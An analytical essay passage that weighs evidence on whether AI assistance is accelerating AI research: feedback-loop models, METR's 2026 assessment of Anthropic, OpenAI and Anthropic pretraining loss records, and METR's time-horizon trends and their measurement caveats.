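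If the elasticity is 0.9, doubling A makes the yearly improvement 2^0.9 = 1.87 times as large. That is less than double, so the percentage growth rate falls by 7%. With an elasticity of 1.1, the yearly improvement becomes 2.14 times as large and the growth rate rises by 7%. When the elasticity is above 1, progress speeds up without any more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

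The elasticity has two parts. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find, and in most industries that economists have studied, this part is well below 1. AI adds another route, because higher efficiency gives more capable models, which then contribute to research. With C for AI capability, the condition is

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

where ε(Ȧ,C), for example, is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to C. If the first term is below 1, the condition can also take the form

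return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort combines people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI agents, weighted by what a company spends on each. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year, the supply of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, and salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. They found no data on the compute that research agents use. Research effort roughly triples each year when that compute is excluded.

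Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining at the largest scale, to tenfold for the whole training process. The return to research is then between ln 2.5/ln 3 = 0.8 and ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1. This range is too wide to show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

Cunningham and colleagues also use the ECI to make a rough estimate of whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. Each additional ECI point would have to raise the productivity of AI research and development (R&D) by at least 15%. Reports from engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. The feedback was therefore about 60% as strong as it needed to be, although they saw ample evidence that it was getting stronger.

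Feedback below the threshold can still make a trend much steeper. Let s be the product of the three factors, and g₀ the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency if AI gave no help. AI's help adds s × g to the growth rate, so

g = g₀ + s × g, which gives g = g₀/(1 − s)

If the numbers of people and chips keep growing at their usual rate, progress eventually becomes twice as fast when s = 0.5 and 2.5 times as fast when s = 0.6. In both cases it then continues at the new pace, so a forecaster who sees the pace double can't conclude that progress will keep accelerating.

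### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence of such a doubling is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic also shared metrics on pretraining and RL, and forecasts for a future model. As Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

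METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

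The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

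METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

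Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The benchmark scores support the doubling, but readers have to trust METR on the 80%. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

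Anthropic's own statements about its pace have also changed. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the speed-up had plausibly exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

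### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, and Cotra calculates how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before if they used to provide half of the total, and 2.5 times as fast if they provided two thirds. Cotra allows for uncertainty by assuming they must improve two to three times as fast.

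Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With compute fixed, doubling output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic employees informally report a twelvefold gain.

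Kwa (2026), also of METR, uses Anthropic's code output to estimate a lower bound on how much AI has raised researchers' effective output. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption about the code may also be wrong, since agents can easily write more code than a job needs.

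A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures for its agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

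Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% does not measure the share of research that AI can do. If they have begun to hand over harder tasks, the doubling since March understates the improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, better shows what work is left for people. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

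The use of agents has grown faster than their success rate. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in November. By August, agents were already running for about three workdays for every workday of human labour. Much of that time may go on attempts that a person would not have bothered to make, which would explain why so much activity produces a proportionally smaller gain in research.

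### Two readings of the doubling

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts METR's estimate and its 80% share. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concludes that AI's help alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. (The shares combine by multiplication, so 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) That puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of rapid automation. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of this below 4%. All six forecasters now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

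They expect such an AI by the end of that year even if progress only continues at its recent pace. They also infer that recent ECI points have each added more to research productivity than earlier points did. If so, the 9% in Cunningham's calculation is out of date, and the feedback may be closer to the threshold.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, offers a rival reading in a comment added after METR published its assessment. Progress at the frontier of all models became about twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found. Breaking the scores down by company shows that this speed-up was at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025, when it also became about twice as fast. Each company's progress followed a roughly straight line before and after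 its change.

So each company sped up once, and the industry is not moving four times as fast as it was at first. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because they weren't yet good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's change should have a different cause, when a late switch to large-scale RL on reasoning would fit the same pattern.

Some of METR's own findings are easier to explain this way. OpenAI's speed-up falls inside METR's baseline period, so including other developers' models should shrink the apparent acceleration, and it does. METR also accepts that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR is confident about training compute, but a switch to RL is still possible because a company can move compute from pretraining to RL without changing the total. One Anthropic researcher quoted by METR favours a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

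But METR saw the company's data on RL and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026, which a switch to RL cannot explain because RL comes after pretraining. This is evidence about OpenAI rather than Anthropic, but it makes a single cause less likely. Most plausibly, RL started Anthropic's acceleration and AI assistance now accounts for a growing share of it. The size of that share is uncertain, and the AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on METR's guess of 80%.

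### Compute for experiments

Even if AI does most of the research, a shortage of chips could slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training. Having ten times as many ideas helps researchers less if they only have enough chips to test the same number as before. Under Cotra's square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in labour would speed up research tenfold. If experiments are harder to replace with labour than the rule assumes, the speed of research would reach a ceiling instead.

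Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that added labour has already doubled progress, and that this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though he finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. The argument assumes that AI caused the doubling. Davidson acknowledges that someone who doubts this should instead conclude that research effort produces more progress than people thought.

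Uneven automation can have the same effect as a shortage of chips. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55% and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Making the same process a hundred times as efficient raises the gain to 1.98-fold, and no improvement to it can raise the gain past twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until most of the compute goes to the part that AI can't improve. The spread in OpenAI's success rates, from 79% to 25%, suggests this is a real possibility.

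The acceleration may also be narrow. Models could become much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can score the result, without improving as quickly at work that is harder to check. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it does not rule this out.

Compute will probably grow, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. The self-sustaining condition leaves out this growth, so it is a stricter test than a forecast for the next year or two requires.

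### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some algorithms save little compute in small training runs and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each token. The design might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

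The return to research has algorithmic progress in its numerator, so overstating that progress overstates the return. If developers discover a method but measure its savings only after training with a thousand times more compute, they credit the algorithm with a gain that partly came from scale. Without the extra compute, the method would have saved much less, and feedback that looked strong enough to sustain itself might not be.

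Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the error is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, before compute has grown much. In his illustration, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. A fair comparison would use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with the 2025 compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the new ones are actually 2.5 times as efficient.

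Correcting the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the return to research by 24%, because the return depends on the logarithm of the gain. If a company had estimated its feedback at 1.2, above the threshold, the true value would be about 0.9, below it. Davidson's numbers are invented, so they don't show how large the correction would be in practice. One estimate from real models suggests that it could be large. Algorithmic progress in pretraining, by that estimate, is 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

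His reply also addresses only the measurement. If researchers can discover some methods only by training at a scale nobody has tried, fixed compute would slow discovery too. Davidson had raised a version of this worry two weeks earlier and counted METR's failure to find bottlenecks as evidence against it, but METR was studying a company whose compute was still growing.

### Telling a lasting acceleration from a single jump

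dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version has a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. It fits the data well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump alone could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones, which kept improving faster than the old trend. That counts against a jump with no change of slope. It doesn't count against nostalgebraist's account, in which the slope changed once.

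Anthropic's scores have recently risen by about 29 AECI points a year, against roughly 15 at the earlier pace. The possibilities lead to different scores a year from now:

| What happened | AECI points gained in the next year | Other evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A single jump | About 15 | Later models of the same size return to the old pace |
| One lasting change of slope | About 29 | The trend stays straight, even as AI does more of the research |
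| Continuing acceleration | Well over 29 | Algorithmic efficiency grows faster each year at the same scale |

A year of scores should be enough to distinguish the first row from the others. Distinguishing the second from the third will take longer, because the error bars are wide and the benchmarks are running out of hard questions. A second bend in OpenAI's trend would help tell them apart, since nostalgebraist's explanation gives no reason to expect one at a company that adopted large-scale RL in 2024.

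Spending figures would help too. Neither the share of training compute that goes to RL nor the amount a researcher spends on agents can keep doubling for long, and a speed-up that depends on either should fade when that growth levels off. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Davidson wants the efficiency figures recalculated at fixed compute. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them along with other figures.

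## Whether pretraining is still improving

Pretraining loss can help separate these explanations, because more RL cannot lower it. In 2024 and 2025, though, many people in the field believed that pretraining had stopped producing better models.

### The stall of 2024 and 2025

Doubts about pretraining began with Orion, the OpenAI model that prompted Scott Sumner's essay on diminishing returns. In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it did not reliably beat GPT-4 at coding. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble with their next models. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left, told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He said that computers keep getting faster but the supply of data is limited because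 "we have but one internet", and he compared its text to a fossil fuel.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it would not top the benchmarks. It cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o. On the AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, it scored 37%, up from GPT-4o's 9%, but the much cheaper reasoning model o3-mini scored 87%. Within months OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API for developers. Many people concluded that larger pretraining runs were no longer worth the money.

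### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models (models as they stand after pretraining), starting with GPT-3.5. It tested all of them on the same sample of its own code, which is not on the public web and so should not be in the training data. OpenAI had relied on this test for years. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a 2025 discussion among that model's developers, quotes their joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

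The values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and, for GPT-4o and later models, from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column shows the geometric mean probability that each model assigned to the correct next token, calculated from its loss.

| Model | Released | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
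|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | Unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

People who were pessimistic about pretraining in 2024 had noticed a real slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

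But the pessimists misjudged GPT-4.5, which was clearly better at prediction than the models around it. OpenAI's naming convention implies that it used about ten times GPT-4's compute. With that increase, total loss would fall from 0.91 to 0.81 under the 2020 exponent of 0.05, or to 0.87 under the slope of 0.02 implied by Chinchilla's fit. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876. This comparison is rough because neither exponent comes from tests on OpenAI's code, but it suggests a modest improvement from a very expensive run rather than a breakdown of the scaling law.

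### The bend in February 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model, and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take almost seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate.

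The sevenfold speed-up depends on the baseline, because the first line averages two different periods. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved. The speed-up is smaller if we count only base models that were the best so far when they were released. On that measure, loss fell by 0.018 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly four times as fast. METR estimates a speed-up of about 4 to 10 times, according to 凤凰网.

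Any acceleration is surprising under a scaling law. In symbols, loss falls each year by about

γ × R × g

where γ is the exponent on compute, R is the reducible loss and g is the growth rate of effective compute (the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple). R shrinks as models improve, so a constant g means a slowdown, and for loss to fall seven times as fast, g has to rise more than sevenfold. If OpenAI's effective compute had already been growing twelvefold a year, the combined rate that Ord's figures imply, it would now have to grow by a factor of 12^7.1, or about 46 million, every year.

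Either the new methods changed the scaling exponent, or the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing far more slowly than twelvefold a year. The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 supports the second explanation.

How large an increase the 2026 fall required depends on the floor, which nobody knows for this text. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154, cutting the loss from 0.90 to 0.761 takes:

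| Assumed floor | Reducible loss before and after | Increase in effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.26 | 16 times |
| 0.6 | 0.30 to 0.16 | 57 times |
| 0.7 | 0.20 to 0.06 | 2,200 times |

A company could achieve an increase of 16 or 57 times by training a much larger model and applying several years of better methods at once, but an increase of 2,200 times would be extraordinary. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from OpenAI's larger runs.

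### Catching up, better algorithms or help from AI

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's models had fallen behind its research and then caught up. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have followed five or six months later. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again on chips it had not been using for pretraining.

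Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which also fits gw's account. Part of the 2026 fall therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to the level that GPT-4.5, an expensive and unpopular model, had reached in early 2025.

Larger training runs account for less of the progress at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so these models used at most about five times as much compute. Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's scaling-law work in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in capability. Anthropic has an interest in making these claims, because it wants lawmakers to stop relying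 on a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. But the claim about compute is specific, and METR independently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

"Algorithmic progress" includes better data as well as better network designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small-scale experiments that better data accounted for most of the gain in compute efficiency between 2019 and 2025.

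Help from AI is a weak explanation for the start of the bend. A model released in February or March 2026 depends on research that people mostly did in 2025, before the training run began. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that take a few hours. AI could have contributed much more to GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model, since agents improved quickly during the year. The loss record alone is not enough to distinguish AI's contribution from the effect of the backlog of human research.

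### Tokenizers and a small test set

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. It also switched tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change.

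Suppose the old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 950. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token adds up to 910 for the whole piece. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token adds up to 859, which is 6% lower, even though the losses per token are almost identical. The switch in tokenizers could have hidden some progress in 2023 and 2024, and correcting for it would make the later bend less sharp.

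A new tokenizer could explain the whole 2026 fall in loss, from 0.902 to 0.761, only if it split the same code into 19% more tokens. Developers have good reason to avoid that, because every extra token takes compute to process.

A small test set is a problem mainly if its contents favour some models over others. Random noise matters less, since every model is tested on the same code and an unusually easy sample would raise all their scores. Ord raised a more serious version of this concern in a second comment. He noted that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress.

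Ivanov checked this on 19 open models by calculating loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous set, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed closely and predicted capability about equally well. That makes Ord's second concern less likely, although OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more than the developers of the open models did.

### Anthropic's curve

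On 4 December a second company's figures provided a better check. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss record in response to OpenAI's. Anthropic's numbers are much lower, at 0.313 for the first Claude and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but the companies use different text and tokenizers, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The losses that 凤凰网 lists give these rates:

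| Period | Loss | Fall per year | Fall per year, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 | 9% |
| Mythos Preview to an internal model (November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 | 17% |

Anthropic's progress also sped up, but more gradually than OpenAI's, by a factor of about two and a half between the first period and the last. METR's two lines for OpenAI correspond to losses falling by roughly 2% a year before the bend and 18% a year after it. So the two companies' losses have recently fallen at about the same percentage rate, and OpenAI's bend is sharper mainly because its earlier progress was slower. This is what we would expect if gw's account is right. But Anthropic sped up without a comparable three-year standstill to make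 up for, which suggests that something else also improved at both companies.

The last row of the table is the least reliable because it compares a released model with one that Anthropic had only used internally, and companies finish a model some time before they release it. Among released models alone, loss fell from 0.250 in April to 0.237 in the autumn, or about 10% a year, only slightly faster than in the previous period. OpenAI's bend is not affected by this problem, because METR excluded the internal model.

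Together, the two records make it very unlikely that one company's tokenizer or test set produced the whole acceleration, but they don't confirm that a sevenfold speed-up is typical of the industry.

### Better models at the same loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale RL brought big gains in capability with "almost no change in loss", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, quotes from Kaplan's article. The scores below are on Anthropic's AECI:

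| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

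This explains why most users never noticed a stall. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, in the middle of the period when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026, by contrast, METR found that capability scores accelerated far less than the improvement in loss did, according to 凤凰网.

The capability gain that accompanies a given drop in loss varies even within one family of recent models. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 points higher than Fable 5.1, but its loss was 0.011 lower. A forecaster who extrapolated linearly from the first step would have predicted a gain of about 26 points for the second.

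Loss still helps predict capability on average across many models. Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models from only their loss and release date, which together explained 90% of the variation. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed about half of the progress.

Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, as overfeed.news reports. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year from GPT-6.2 Astra's level, OpenAI will release a model in that range in about five or six months. At the rate that held until early 2026, it would take about three to four years. Extrapolation can estimate when loss will reach that range, with an uncertainty that depends on the cause of the bend, but it can't predict which abilities will appear there, because nobody knew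 in advance that mathematics would come at 0.76.

Loss may also become less useful once companies use it to set a limit, as Pachocki proposes. Kaplan warns that a developer could make loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. The developer would give up almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. The records published in 2026 may be more trustworthy than later ones because they describe models that developers trained before any such limit existed.

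### What follows for the four views

Extrapolators can fairly count the stall as another case of people declaring a slowdown too early, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly about fourteen months after Sutskever's talk. But their method would have failed on the loss curve. Someone who extrapolated OpenAI's loss trend in February 2026 would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 by November, but the loss fell by well over 0.1. The ECI was easier to extrapolate through those years because RL made up for the stall in pretraining. This favours extrapolating measures of the finished model over measures of a single stage of training.

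People who expect diminishing returns should give up the claim that pretraining has stopped improving, but they can keep the scaling law, which is consistent with the records. If OpenAI was mostly using up a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, and the next large step will again need a large increase in effective compute. McCandlish's figures are harder to reconcile with their view, because they suggest that a developer can stay at the frontier without continually increasing the size of its training runs. But Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for research, since experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it. Demand for compute may have shifted from the final run to the work that precedes it.

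Some critics of the autoregressive design can no longer use an argument they had borrowed, that a plateau in pretraining confirmed the limits they predicted. Critics' main claims are about reliability and the physical world, and a lower loss on OpenAI's code is little evidence for or against those claims.

The bend is compatible with the view that AI will speed up research, but it doesn't prove it. The first part came too early for agents to have done much, and catching up explains much of the rest. The next year should be more informative. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If AI assistance is driving the improvement, loss at a fixed amount of training compute should keep falling at least as fast as it did in 2026, even after OpenAI has applied all its unused research.

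## Whether measured capability is growing exponentially

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence from measures of finished models that AI ability grows exponentially. A horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike the number of transistors on a chip, and its growth rate depends partly on which tasks METR includes. Whether exponential growth in the horizon means exponential growth in ability also depends on how much more ability each extra hour represents.

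### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. About four people usually attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid set of times and used an expert's figure instead.

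Each model then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which its success rate is 50%. At GPT-5's release, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Fitting the curve to those two points gives a β of about 0.8 and predicted success rates of 66% on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

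This logistic curve compares one model's results on tasks of different lengths. It says nothing about whether progress over time is S-shaped.

Finally, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date, and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not guarantee exponential growth.

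### Doubling times and error bars

In March 2025 METR reported that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision from January, enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer. The long-run figure stayed at seven months, partly because METR reused the old values for models from before 2023. The more recent trend became steeper:

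| Models released | Task set | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17 times |

On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes make the trend steeper because GPT-4 is the earlier model. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the choice of tasks alone can change the measured growth rate by about a quarter.

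The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. In the revision, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

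Those intervals leave out some of the error in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added that uncertainty, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

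Multiplying every human time by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility, which nobody outside METR can check.

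### Running out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so measuring it requires tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few failures on the longest tasks, many different curves fit the results, and METR could hardly put an upper limit on the horizon. METR's David Rein told the newsletter Understanding AI that the result was very noisy. The human completion times were also least reliable for the long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

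METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the revised set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR could therefore use the revised set to show that the best models of 2026 were better than those of 2025, but not to measure how much better.

On 20 November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. Cotra had calculated that the 2019–2025 pace would give a horizon of a little under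 20 hours by the end of 2026.

Part of that rise may come from the new tasks, as happened in January. But the January change moved no model's estimate by more than 57%, and a 40-hour week is more than seven times Opus 4.5's horizon, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### The logistic curve of February 2026

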